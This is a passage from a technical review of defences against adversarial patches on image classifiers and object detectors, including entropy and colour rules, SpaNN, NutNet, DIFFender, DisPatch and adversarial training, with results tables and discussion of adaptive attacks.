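The result is zero if the two are independent, and 1 bit if they are always equal and are black half the time and white half the time. The group found abnormally high values in regions that overlap a patch. Comparing each chunk only with its neighbours, rather than the whole image, cut the time for this step from about 250 to 60 milliseconds. The published pseudocode passes only the chunks to the isolation forest, so it is unclear how PatchBlock combines the two signals.

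The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, with PatchBlock running on a laptop.

| Defence, classifier and attack | Clean, no defence, % | Attacked, no defence, % | Attacked, with defence, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODDR, ResNet-152, Brown's patch | 81.2 | 39.3 | 79.1 |
| ODDR, ResNet-152, LaVAN | 81.2 | 10.1 | 74.1 |
| ODDR, ResNet-50, Brown's patch | 78.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| PatchBlock, ResNet-50, Brown's patch | 79.5 | 3.0 | 68.7 |
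| PatchBlock, ResNet-50, LaVAN | 81.1 | 6.0 | 72.3 |
| PatchBlock, vision transformer, Brown's patch | 83.9 | 0.0 | 77.9 |

PatchBlock was tested against a much stronger version of Brown's patch than ODDR was, so its lower accuracy does not show that it is the worse defence. Its reported lead over other methods is also doubtful, because their figures seem to come from a different experiment with a weaker attack. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare PatchBlock's 68.7% accuracy on ResNet-50 with 60% for Jujutsu and 53.9% for Localized Gradient Smoothing, two earlier removal defences. *ODDR* reports the same two figures for ResNet-152, under an attack that left accuracy at 39.3%.

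Speed is the stronger argument for PatchBlock. It took 0.32 seconds per image, compared with 0.43 for ODDR and 1.13 for Jedi, an entropy-based defence. This is still slow for a moving car. On the smallest device tested, PatchBlock took more than four times as long as ResNet-50, and it took about 1.4 seconds for each of the larger images used in person detection. A car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time.

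The paper's threat model assumes an attacker who knows the defence, but the experiments use only standard patches, none of them optimised against PatchBlock. The paper calls the loss of accuracy on clean images minimal but doesn't give separate figures with and without the defence.

### Entropy as a score

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for regions with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. If a share $p_v$ of the pixels in a window has the value $v$, the entropy is

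$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A window of a single shade has an entropy of 0 bits, a window that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and a window with all 256 brightness levels equally common has 8 bits. The arrangement of the pixels doesn't affect the entropy, so a black and white checkerboard has 1 bit, as does a window with a black left half and a white right half.

Jedi computes entropy in a sliding window and keeps the regions where the entropy exceeds a threshold based on the image and on statistics from clean images. It then discards scattered spots, uses an autoencoder to complete the shape of the patch, and repaints the area. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detected 90% of patches on average and corrected up to 94% of successful attacks. Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *IAP* (2025), Brown's patch succeeded 46.8% of the time against Jedi, and low-visibility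 patches got past all six patch defences in the comparison.

### Limits on colour and fine detail

ODDR looks for regions that are rare within one image. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, instead compare each region with what is normal for a collection of images. Their ideal defence would replace any input with the nearest normal image, but nobody knows how to describe all normal images, so they approximate it with three rules that remove particular kinds of abnormality.

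The frequency rule targets fine detail. A discrete cosine transform writes each 8-by-8-pixel window as a sum of wave patterns, from slow to rapid changes in brightness, and the rule adds up the strengths of the rapid ones. If the total is high across a large, roughly rectangular area, the defence blacks out that area. Outlines of real objects also contain rapid changes, so the rule ignores windows in which a depth map shows an edge, which requires a camera or sensor that measures distance. Adversarial Spectrum Defense applies thresholds to wavelet coefficients for a similar purpose.

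The hue rule divides the colour wheel into 16 hues and blacks out a pixel if the 9-by-9 window around it contains at least 11 of these hues and is strongly coloured on average. The rare-colour rule divides all colours into 4,096 bins and allows only those that average more than one pixel per training image. Only 1,362 bins pass, and the defence changes any other colour to the nearest permitted one.

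Feng's group tested the rules on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, with Faster R-CNN as the object detector. They measured AP averaged over object classes.

| Situation | AP, % | False objects per image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 44.67 | 0.81 |
| Attacked, no defence | 19.33 | 7.2 |
| Clean, all three rules | 44.67 | 0.79 |
| Attacker ignores the rules | 44.33 | 0.89 |
| Adaptive, limited colours | 43.33 | 1.3 |
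| Adaptive, greyscale | 38.00 | 3.3 |

The patch harmed the object detector mainly by making it report objects that weren't there. Under attack and without the defence, the detector still found 51.6% of the real objects, compared with 52.7% on clean images.

Both adaptive attacks put a cross, 8 pixels wide, through the middle of the patch to break up the rectangle that the frequency rule detects. One also kept the colours within the permitted range. The other made the patch greyscale, so the colour rules had no hues to detect, and was more successful. With only the frequency rule in place, AP under the best adaptive attack was 18.33%, slightly worse than with no defence. Adding the hue rule raised the worst-case AP to 36.67%, which suggests that giving up colour weakens an attack. But the attacks ran for only 100 steps, and Feng and colleagues expect that better ones exist, such as attacks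 that include the rules in the loss function instead of correcting the patch after each step.

### Many thresholds instead of one

All these methods depend on thresholds, and an adaptive attacker can try to stay just below them. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, showed that a count of high-entropy regions separates clean from patched images at some thresholds but not at others. Their detector therefore uses a range of thresholds. It flags patched images but does not remove the patch.

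SpaNN adds up the outputs of the vision model's first layer at each location to get a single activity map. It then marks the locations whose activity is above a threshold, using 20 thresholds from 0% to 95% of the highest activity in steps of 5%. At each threshold, a clustering algorithm groups adjacent marked locations, and SpaNN records the number of marked locations, the number of clusters, the average distance between locations in a cluster, and how much this distance varies. A small neural network uses these 80 numbers to decide whether the image contains a patch.

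In patched images, the number of marked locations drops off at a lower threshold than in clean ones, probably because the patch raises the maximum activity. If typical activity is 4 and the maximum is 10, a 30% threshold is 3, which typical locations pass. If a patch raises the maximum to 20, the 30% threshold becomes 6, and they no longer pass. A second patch leaves this pattern much the same, and the computing time does not grow with the number of patches.

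The next table gives each method's detection accuracy for patches that fooled the vision model. Detection accuracy is the share of images that the method correctly identified as clean or patched. Half of the images in each test set were patched, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Images and patches | SpaNN, % | Themis, % | Jedi, % | NAPGuard, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one per person | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
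| INRIA, two per person | 95.1 | 92.6 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Pascal VOC, one per object | 86.1 | 80.5 | 65.2 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet, one | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, two | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet, four | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

Themis covers one active area at a time and raises an alarm if the prediction changes. This works very well for one patch on ImageNet but fails when a second patch keeps the wrong prediction in place. Jedi also missed most patches that had failed to fool the classifier, because this test counted an alarm only if Jedi's repainting changed the label.

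SpaNN's small network needs patched images for training, and Byrd Victorica and colleagues retrained it for every dataset. On ImageNet, the training and test patches came from the same attack method, although each was optimised for its own image. SpaNN had not been trained on the kind of patch used for INRIA and Pascal VOC, so those results are a better guide to its performance on new attacks. The group also trained a version on clean images only, with random numbers in place of attacks. Over all single patches on ImageNet, whether or not they worked, this version reached 93.8%, compared with 96.6% for the usual version. On Pascal VOC it reached 84.2%, compared with 95.7%.

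In the adaptive test on INRIA, the attacker minimised a weighted sum of the usual attack loss and SpaNN's score. As the weight on evasion increased, the patches lost effectiveness against the undefended object detector faster than they became hard to detect. But thresholding and clustering give no useful gradient, so it isn't clear how directly the optimisation could lower the score. The result is encouraging but does not rule out a better attack.

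### Harmless regions that look like patches

These defences work only if patches are busier or rarer than ordinary scenery, but many harmless things are also busy or rare. The following table shows how each measure would probably respond to some of them.

| Region | Entropy | Fine detail | Many strong hues | Rare within the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettering on a sign | Low | High | No | Often |
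| Foliage | High | High | No | Only if there is little of it |
| Brightly printed shirt | High | High | Yes | Usually |
| Unconstrained patch | High | High | Yes | Usually |

Combining measures helps with lettering and foliage. Feng's hue rule changed an average of 33 pixels per clean training image when it required strong colours, and 1,320 when it did not. The printed shirt has the same entries as the patch, so combining these measures would not separate them. This is a problem for person detection in particular, because attackers often put their patches on clothing.

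A defence that looks for rare features can also flag clean parts of an image. Feng's rare-colour rule changed 4,798 clean pixels and 2,813 patch pixels per test image, because some colours that were rare in the training images were common in the test images. The object detector's AP didn't drop, since most colours changed only to a similar shade. ODDR could give its highest scores to fragments of the stop sign even without a sticker on it, because a small red sign may well be the most unusual object in a picture of a street.

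### What an attacker gives up

To pass these tests, an attacker must avoid strong colours, fine detail and large continuous areas. This rules out most possible patches but leaves an enormous number. For example, there are $2^{2500}$, or about $10^{752}$, black-and-white patches of 50 by 50 pixels, all with no hues and an entropy of at most 1 bit.

Whether enough of these patches still fool the model depends on the model and the task. Feng's greyscale patch reduced AP by about a quarter as much as the unrestricted patch did. The smooth patches that evaded the residual-based defence from Arvinte's group still fooled the classifier. The black and white stickers on Eykholt's stop sign also fooled the classifier, although nobody designed them to evade these defences. They had almost no fine detail and very low entropy, so Jedi would probably have missed them.

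## Locating and repainting patches with autoencoders and diffusion models

Defences that look for high entropy, odd colours or fine detail depend on hand-picked features. A generative model can instead learn from clean images what small regions usually look like. It then rebuilds each region of a new image, and the defence covers or repaints the regions that the model rebuilt poorly.

### Rebuilding an image in small blocks

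*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes NutNet, a removal defence for object detectors. NutNet cuts a 416-by-416-pixel image into 1,024 blocks of 13 by 13 pixels, and an autoencoder rebuilds each block separately. An upright square patch that covers 2% of the image is about 59 pixels wide, so at least nine blocks lie entirely inside it, wherever it falls on the grid. Clean scenery can't dilute the reconstruction error in those blocks, but it can when a defence gives the whole image one score.

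Lin's group based the block size on published attacks, in which the smallest patches that worked were about a thirtieth of the image's height. Small blocks also need only a small model. The autoencoder has about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than 1 million in SAC (Segment and Complete) and more than 25 million in PatchZero. However, smaller blocks mean more decisions per picture. If 0.1% of clean blocks had errors above the threshold, NutNet would mark about one block in every clean picture.

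An autoencoder that trains only on clean blocks has a further problem. It tends to learn to copy whatever it receives, including patches, because copying is an easy way to get a low error. Lin and colleagues prevent this with what they call destructive training. They paste stretched and scaled pieces of random noise into clean images, and train the autoencoder to turn those altered images into noise instead of reproducing them. In outline, training minimises

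$$\text{Dist}(x, E(x)) + |\mu(E(\tilde{x}))| + \text{Dist}(\sigma^2(E(\tilde{x})), 1)$$

Here $x$ is a clean input, $\tilde{x}$ is one with noise pasted in, $E$ is the autoencoder and Dist is the reconstruction error. The first term trains the autoencoder to copy clean inputs accurately. The other two push the output for $\tilde{x}$ towards a mean $\mu$ of 0 and a variance $\sigma^2$ of 1, so that it looks nothing like the input. The autoencoder never trains on an adversarial patch, and a version trained with a different kind of noise worked about as well.

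### From block errors to a mask

NutNet marks a block if its average error is above one threshold, and a pixel if its own error is above another. It then greys out only the marked pixels inside marked blocks. The block test finds the patch but would also cover clean pixels around its edges. The pixel test leaves those out because it follows the patch's outline, but on its own it would also cover stray pixels all over the picture.

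When there is no attack, using both tests reduces accuracy less than using either one alone. With YOLOv3 as the object detector, average precision (AP) on clean pictures of people was 96.1% without a defence, 95.1% with both tests, 91.2% with the block test alone and 89.5% with the pixel test alone.

Setting the thresholds involves a trade-off between the two kinds of attack. With both thresholds at their lowest, YOLOv2 never reported a fake person, but its AP on clean images was 80.0%. With both at their highest, clean AP rose to 87.7%, but the AP for the fake person was 45.7%. A patch that hides someone may stop working when it loses part of its pattern, but one that imitates a person can apparently lose more and still work.

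### NutNet's results

The table gives some of the AP values Lin and colleagues measured. For appearing attacks, in which the patch makes the object detector report an object that isn't there, they counted the fake object as real, so a lower AP is better.

| Attack and object detector | No defence, % | SAC, % | Jedi, % | NutNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding people, YOLOv2 | 31.0 | 43.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
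| Hiding people, YOLOv3 | 20.6 | 45.6 | 63.0 | 83.7 |
| Hiding people, naturalistic patch, YOLOv2 | 63.7 | 57.5 | 50.5 | 70.8 |
| Hiding people, naturalistic patch, YOLOv4 | 87.7 | 72.3 | 72.8 | 85.1 |
| Hiding everything from a corner, YOLOv3 | 29.9 | 37.3 | 39.5 | 43.8 |
| Fake stop sign, YOLOv3 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 8.1 |
| Fake person, YOLOv2 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 90.6 | 1.4 |

NutNet's clearest advantage is on appearing attacks, which SAC and Jedi hardly affected. However, it made detection slightly worse in the naturalistic attack on YOLOv4, where the patch alone lowered AP from 95.5% to 87.7% and adding NutNet lowered it to 85.1%.

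Lin's group also filmed printed patches. One patch hid a person from YOLOv2 in 83.0% of frames without NutNet and 0.7% with it. For a fake stop sign, the rate fell from 96.3% to 0%. They made one video of at least 40 seconds for each patch, so there were far fewer independent tests than frames.

NutNet increased the object detector's running time by about 8%, while SAC roughly halved its speed and Jedi reduced it to around one frame per second. Of the methods here that use generative models, NutNet is the only one whose designers claim it is fast enough for a moving car.

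### What a diffusion model does

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. In training, its designers mix each clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\, \epsilon$$

The number $a$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. At $a = 0.25$, for example, half of each pixel's original value remains, along with noise of standard deviation 0.87. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise, and reversing the formula gives an estimate of the clean image:

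$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{a}}$$

A single estimate from a very noisy image is blurry, so the model normally removes the noise in many small steps. Starting from pure noise produces a new image, while starting from a photograph with some noise added produces a similar photograph, with details that are probable under the model.

DiffPure, an earlier defence against faint perturbations of the whole image, adds noise to drown out the perturbation and then denoises the image to restore the picture. *DIFFender* (Kang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found that this does not work for patches, because noise strong enough to destroy the patch also destroys the rest of the scene. When images were first processed with DiffPure, a classifier correctly labelled only 10.5% of those with Brown's patch, and only 65.2% of clean images that it would otherwise have got right.

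### DIFFender

Kang's group found that when they denoised the same attacked image several times at a medium noise level, the versions matched across most of the scene but differed visibly where the patch was. They suggest that the model has learned only the distribution of real images, so its estimates are inaccurate for a pattern far more complex than anything in those images, or for a sticker that does not belong in the scene.

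DIFFender uses these differences to find the patch. Its model, Stable Diffusion, accepts a text prompt that steers the result. The defence adds noise to the image and makes two quick one-step estimates of the clean version, $x_a$ with a prompt such as "adversarial" and $x_b$ with an empty prompt. It repeats this three times with new noise, averages the differences and applies a threshold:

$$\hat{M} = \text{Binarize}\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} |x_a^i - x_b^i|\right)$$

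The estimates are blurry, but only the difference between them matters. DIFFender then smooths the resulting mask to remove specks and expands it slightly to cover the patch's edges. The same diffusion model then repaints the masked area from its surroundings, this time with a prompt such as "clean". Repainting takes the full series of denoising steps, but the defence can skip it when it finds no patch.

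The prompts can be ordinary words, but Kang and colleagues got better results with lists of numbers tuned on eight attacked images. The tuning used the true position of each patch and the clean version of each image. The best version of DIFFender therefore learns from patches, though from very few.

DIFFender was tested on 512 ImageNet images that the Inception-v3 classifier labelled correctly when clean. Each patch covered 5% of the image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy. In the version marked "blanked", DIFFender set the masked area to zero instead of repainting it.

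| Attack | No defence, % | SAC, % | DIFFender, prompts in words, % | DIFFender, tuned, blanked, % | DIFFender, tuned, repainted, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 92.8 | 87.3 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| Brown's patch, adaptive | 0.0 | 84.2 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| LaVAN, adaptive | 8.2 | 65.2 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 71.9 |
| GDPA, not adaptive | 64.8 | 68.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Cartoon-like stickers, not adaptive | 39.8 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 48.0 | 53.5 |

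Tuning raised accuracy by 10.4 points against Brown's patch, the attack used in the eight examples, but only by about 4 to 6 points against the others. The weakest result is against real stickers, where the attacker chooses only the position. These stickers do less damage than LaVAN to an undefended classifier but more to one defended by DIFFender.

When computing gradients for the adaptive attacks, the group used approximations for the parts of the defence that have no useful gradient, such as the threshold. They ran 100 steps of optimisation, which is a serious attempt but a short one for a defence with so much randomness.

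In *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) extended the work and found that accuracy also depended on patch size. It stayed between 86% and 88% for patches of up to 5% of the image, then dropped to 70.5% at 10% and 56.6% at 15%. Larger patches leave less of the object visible, which makes it harder to repaint or recognise.

### DiffPAD

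*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shrinks the image, has a diffusion model restore it to full size guided by the small version, and checks how closely each region matches the original, instead of comparing two prompts. If the shrinking factor is 4, the model must generate 16 pixels from each remaining one. It fills in detail typical of real images, which should be close to the original for a tree or a wall but far from it for a patch. The method takes one pass through the diffusion process and needs no prompts or tuning.

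DiffPAD then has to decide how large a difference counts as a patch. Fu and colleagues prove that the difference between an attacked image $x^a$ and its restored version $\hat{x}^a$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$\|\hat{x}^a - x^a\| \le 2\varepsilon |A| + C$$

where $|A|$ is the area of the patch, $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly it can change the image, and $C$ does not depend on the patch. This led them to raise the threshold in proportion to the average error over the whole image, and they found a roughly linear relation between that error and the best threshold for several attacks and classifiers. But the theorem only limits how large the error can be. It does not guarantee that a patch will produce a large one, and a smooth patch that loses little when shrunk might produce almost none.

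After applying the threshold, DiffPAD slides a window over the result to find a single square patch, which it repaints with the same diffusion model. At each denoising step, it combines the known pixels $y$ with the model's current estimate $\hat{x}_0$:

$$\tilde{x}_0 = \frac{M \odot y + \eta\, \hat{x}_0}{M + \eta}$$

The mask $M$ is 1 outside the patch and 0 inside it. Inside the patch, the formula gives the model's estimate. Outside, the result stays close to the known pixel when $\eta$ is small. Fu's group reports better accuracy than earlier defences against both ordinary and adaptive attacks on image classification and face recognition. Assuming one square patch restricts the method, since Eykholt's stop-sign attack used several separate rectangles.

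### DisPatch

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) regenerates the whole image before locating the patch. It divides a 512-by-512-pixel image into 32 by 32 squares, labelled "black" or "white" in a checkerboard pattern. A diffusion model repaints the black squares using the white ones as context, then does the reverse. The two sets of repainted squares are then combined into a new image.

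DisPatch then measures how much each pixel changed and sorts the pixels into two groups with k-means, a clustering algorithm. It uses the new values for the group that changed more and the original values for the rest. This method needs no threshold, but k-means always finds two groups, so DisPatch also replaces part of every clean image. It would need a further test to tell whether an image contains a patch.

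Ma's group tested DisPatch on INRIA photographs with three kinds of patch, using YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DETR as object detectors. Average AP under attack was 68.6% without a defence, 81.2% with NutNet, 87.2% with PAD (which locates patches with the help of a general segmentation model) and 89.3% with DisPatch. On clean images, DisPatch raised AP from 93.9% to 95.1%, probably because the diffusion model and the object detectors had all trained on COCO, so the repainted areas looked more like the object detectors' training data.

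Appearing attacks were harder to stop. On 873 photographs from the APRICOT dataset, patches that could produce any kind of fake object succeeded 42.4% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with NutNet and 24.8% with DisPatch. NutNet's near-perfect results on digitally inserted fakes therefore only partly hold for photographs of printed patches.

DisPatch took 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 4 metres in that time, and Ma and colleagues recommend the method mainly for recorded surveillance video. With 50 denoising steps instead of 5, DisPatch took ten times as long and was no more accurate.

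### The designers' own adaptive tests

Lin's and Ma's groups both tested an attacker who minimises $L + \alpha R$, where $L$ is low when the patch hides a person, $R$ is the reconstruction error that the defence detects, and $\alpha$ is the weight on evading the defence. The table gives AP for YOLOv3. The two groups used different patch sizes, so the defences are not directly comparable.

| Defence and patch | YOLOv3 alone, % | YOLOv3 with the defence, % |
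|---|---|---|
| NutNet, ordinary patch | 20.6 | 83.7 |
| NutNet, $\alpha$ below 1 | 42.9 | 76.9 |
| NutNet, $\alpha$ above 1 | 63.0 | 80.5 |
| DisPatch, ordinary patch | 49.8 | 90.3 |
| DisPatch, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 76.1 | 90.8 |
| DisPatch, $\alpha = 5$ | 85.7 | 90.4 |

As $\alpha$ rose, the patches evaded the defences more often but lost most of their effectiveness. Both groups conclude that the two goals conflict. As further evidence, they show that the gradients of $L$ and $R$ pointed in roughly opposite directions throughout the optimisation.

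The gradients are weaker evidence than they seem. The weighted sum stops improving when $\nabla L + \alpha \nabla R = 0$, so at the end of any such attack, even a successful one, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero.

A better attack might drop the weighted sum. The attacker only has to keep the error under NutNet's thresholds, and could ignore $R$ once the error is that small. DisPatch has no fixed threshold, but an attacker might be able to mislead its clustering with a decoy. Suppose ordinary pixels change by 0.1, the patch by 0.35 and the decoy by 1.0, and that the patch and the decoy each cover 5% of the picture. K-means then groups the patch with the ordinary pixels and puts the decoy in the other group, so DisPatch repaints only the decoy. Ma's group did not test a decoy, and later adaptive attacks by other researchers have weakened defences of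 this kind more than the designers' own attacks did.

### One stop sign from start to finish

Suppose a camera photographs a stop sign with a brightly patterned sticker over one letter. The defence rebuilds the picture, marks the areas where the rebuilt version differs from the original, covers or repaints them, and passes the result to the vision model.

The defence can fail by missing the patch. NutNet missed patches mainly in dark photographs, though Lin and colleagues point out that a patch usually loses most of its effect in such light. A plain black rectangle could be a more serious problem, because an autoencoder that reconstructs shadows and dark windows well will probably reconstruct the rectangle well too.

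If the defence covers only part of a patch, some adversarial pixels reach the vision model, but this may do little harm. When Lin's group blanked out a random half of the pixels in a patch that hid people from YOLOv2, AP rose from 21.8% to 72.2%. In a separate test, NutNet covered 97% of the patch pixels. But nobody had optimised the YOLOv2 patch to work with missing pixels, and an attacker could do so by blanking out random pixels at every step of the patch's training.

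The mask may also cover harmless parts of the image, such as the remaining letters. In Kang's experiments, blanking out the areas that DIFFender wrongly marked on clean images made the classifier lose 13.7% of its correct answers. Repainting those areas instead reduced the loss to 8.6%.

The damage can be much greater when the images differ from the diffusion model's training data. Wei's group put DIFFender in front of YOLOv3 on infrared images of pedestrians. The unmodified defence made YOLOv3 miss the pedestrian in 42.2% of the clean images, all of which it had handled correctly without the defence. The group then used 10 examples to teach the diffusion model what infrared images look like and retuned the defence on eight attacked images, which reduced the figure to 7.0%.

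Even a perfect mask doesn't recover the part of the image under the patch. Lin's group compared patches hidden by NutNet with plain grey squares of the same size and found nearly the same average precision (AP). For the largest patches, AP was 34.4% with NutNet and 33.4% with grey squares, but only 2.3% when the patch was left visible. NutNet had removed almost all of the adversarial effect, and most of the remaining loss came from covering the person.

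Repainting can recover some of this. When Lin and colleagues added a separate repainting network to NutNet, AP under one attack rose from 75.9% to 80.3%, but the speed fell from 41 to 18 frames per second. However, the network can only infer the missing content from what surrounds it. The outline and remaining letters of a stop sign make a missing letter easy to infer, but the rim of a speed-limit sign looks the same around a 30 as around an 80. If the network paints in the wrong digit, the classifier may misread the sign with high confidence, whereas a grey square would at least have kept its confidence low.

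These defences can also erase objects from an image or cause false detections. When Ma's group used larger squares in the checkerboard, some squares covered small objects completely, leaving no visible part to guide the diffusion model in restoring them. In one picture, this badly damaged a snowboard and its rider's head and feet. PAD found the patches in several APRICOT photographs and painted them black, but the object detectors then reported the black shapes as objects.

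### Segmenters that learn from example patches

SAC, PatchZero and NAPGuard find patches more directly, by training on images in which the patch positions are known. SAC uses a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel as patch or not. A second step completes the shape of the marked region in case the network found only part of the patch, and SAC then removes the completed region. PatchZero works similarly but uses a larger network and sets the marked pixels to zero. NAPGuard, which particularly targets naturalistic patches, draws boxes around patches as an object detector does around objects.

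These methods don't assume anything about how well a generative model can rebuild a patch, and they can learn to recognise ordinary-looking patches if the training set contains enough similar ones. They are less reliable on unfamiliar patches. In Kang's ImageNet tests with a second classifier, SAC nearly matched DIFFender against Brown's patch, at 92.8% compared with 94.5%. In Lin's tests on people wearing adversarial clothing, SAC reduced YOLOv2's AP from 64.7% to 54.0%, while NutNet raised it to 78.1%. Lin and colleagues suspect that SAC had been trained mostly on large rectangular patches. They also note that PatchZero uses a different segmenter for each task.

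The two approaches differ partly in degree. DIFFender's tuning uses eight example patches, and NutNet uses noise blocks in place of examples, much as Braunegg's group used random squares to train an object detector to find patches. A defender who can't predict what the next patch will look like has good reason to prefer a method that needs few or no examples.

That defender then depends on the patch being unlike clean images, and naturalistic patches weaken this assumption. In Ma's tests on YOLOv3 without a defence, the naturalistic patch did much less harm than the ordinary one, with AP at 70.7% compared with 49.8%. With DisPatch the order reversed, and AP was 84.0% for the naturalistic patch and 90.3% for the ordinary one. NutNet produced the same reversal on YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. An attacker who expects this kind of defence may therefore do better with a weaker patch that looks like a natural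 image.

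## Training the model on patches

Adversarial training can work against a naturalistic patch because it does not rely on the patch looking unusual. The main difficulty is finding good patches to train on. The most harmful patch depends on the model's parameters, which change at every training step, so the trainer has to keep searching for new patches.

### The objective

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another:

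$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{P,\,M}\; L\big(f_\theta((1-M)\odot x + M\odot P),\, y\big)\right]$$

As before, $P$ is the patch and $M$ is the mask that fixes its position on the image $x$. The model $f_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and the loss $L$ is large when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The inner maximization finds the worst patch for each image, and the outer minimization finds the model with the lowest average loss against such patches.

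Trainers approximate the inner maximum with gradient steps. Each step changes every value in the patch by a small amount $\eta$, in whichever direction raises the loss, and then clips the result to the legal range:

$$P \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(P + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_P L)\big)$$

Gradient steps improve the patch's content but not its position, because a patch moves in whole pixels and so its position has no gradient. The trainer has to try different positions and compare the losses.

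### Choosing the position first

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained a face recognition model on 224-by-224-pixel pictures with square patches of 70 by 70 pixels, about 10% of the area. A patch of that size fits in 155 × 155 = 24,025 positions. Trying every position with 50 gradient steps each would take about 1.2 million passes through the network for one image in one training step, compared with one pass in ordinary training.

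Wu and colleagues avoided most of this work by choosing the position before the content. They slid a grey rectangle over the image, kept the position where it raised the loss most, and optimised the pixels only there. Moving the rectangle 5 pixels at a time leaves 961 positions, so the total falls to about 1,011 passes. A faster version, which takes about 81 passes, computes the gradient on the clean image once and tries the rectangle only at the 30 positions where the gradient is strongest.

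The shortcut depends on an optimised patch doing the most harm in the same place as a grey rectangle. But a grey rectangle can only hide things, while an adversarial patch can also work beside the object, so the search may favour patches that cover the object over those in other positions.

The training still helped a great deal. When patches like Brown's covered 10% of the picture, the undefended face model was 41.2% accurate and the trained model 97.3%. On 40 pictures of stop signs, attacked with the sticker layout of Eykholt's group, an undefended classifier was 25% accurate and the trained one 90.5%. The best classifier trained on faint perturbations of the whole image reached only 42.5%, so robustness to faint changes carried over poorly to stickers.

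### Moving the patch during the attack

The test with Brown's patch was fairly easy because the attacker had to make one patch that worked on many faces at random positions. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, trained and tested with patches optimised separately for each image. They used 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and of German traffic signs, with 8-by-8-pixel patches. The patches had to stay out of the central 10 by 10 pixels so that they would not cover the object's essential features.

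The method optimizes the patch's position and content together. After each gradient step, it tries moving the patch 2 pixels up, down, left and right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most, if any does. With these four trials, each step takes about five times as much computation. A faster version tries one random direction, which only doubles the computation.

The table gives the share of test images that each model got wrong under the strongest attack, which optimised the patch's position and had 33 random starts per image. In the "equal cost" columns, every training method had 50 forward passes per attack. In the other columns, each had 25 gradient steps per attack, however many passes those took.

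| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, 25 steps, % wrong | CIFAR-10, equal cost, % wrong | Signs, 25 steps, % wrong | Signs, equal cost, % wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | – | 98.8 | – |
| Random pixels, random position | 99.9 | – | 79.9 | – |
| Optimised, fixed position | 85.1 | 76.9 | 93.9 | 91.6 |
| Optimised, random position | 63.3 | 35.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 |
| Optimised, one random move per step | 62.8 | 62.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
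| Optimised, best of four moves per step | 45.1 | 56.5 | 10.6 | 23.2 |

Training on patches of random pixels barely helped the CIFAR-10 model, so training with parts of the image hidden does not prepare a model for an optimised patch. Keeping the patch in a fixed position also worked poorly. It is less clear whether optimising the position justifies the computation. On CIFAR-10, the best result came from random positions with 50 gradient steps, which took fewer passes than the 25-step search with four moves. On the traffic signs, the less compute-intensive search did best when the methods were compared at equal computation.

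The results also depend heavily on how many steps the attack runs. Rao and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 model that they had trained on patches placed at random positions and optimized for 25 steps. Using three random starts, the attack made the model misclassify 16.4% of images after 10 steps, 18.1% after 100 and 57.2% after 1,000, so stopping at 100 steps would have made the model seem much more robust than it was.

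### Generating and reusing patches

A patch that works on many images can take minutes to optimise, which is too long to repeat at every training step. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) trained a second network, the generator, to produce such patches. It takes a target class and some random numbers and outputs a patch in less than a second. They first trained the generator until its patches fooled the classifier about 80% of the time, then updated the generator and the classifier in turn. They also gave extra weight to clean images of the target classes, because a classifier attacked with "toaster" patches during training might otherwise learn never to predict "toaster".

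On ImageNet, patches covering 10% of the picture reduced the accuracy of VGG-19, a standard classifier, to 4.1%. After training on patches, its accuracy was 64.2% against patches made for the original classifier and 41.0% against new ones made for the trained classifier. The new patches produced the attacker's chosen label on only 5.3% of images, so most of the errors were other wrong labels. Training took two to three hours on one graphics card.

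The gap between old and new patches was far larger for object detectors. In *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse used a similar generator to train several models against patches that make them report false objects. On one version of Faster R-CNN, training raised average precision (AP) from 3.9% to 33.1% against patches made for the original model. This was close to the trained model's 36.4% with patches of random noise, which cover the picture without attacking the model. Against patches made for the trained model, AP was only 5.6%. The model had mostly learned to resist a particular set of patches. Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator did not produce enough different attacks.

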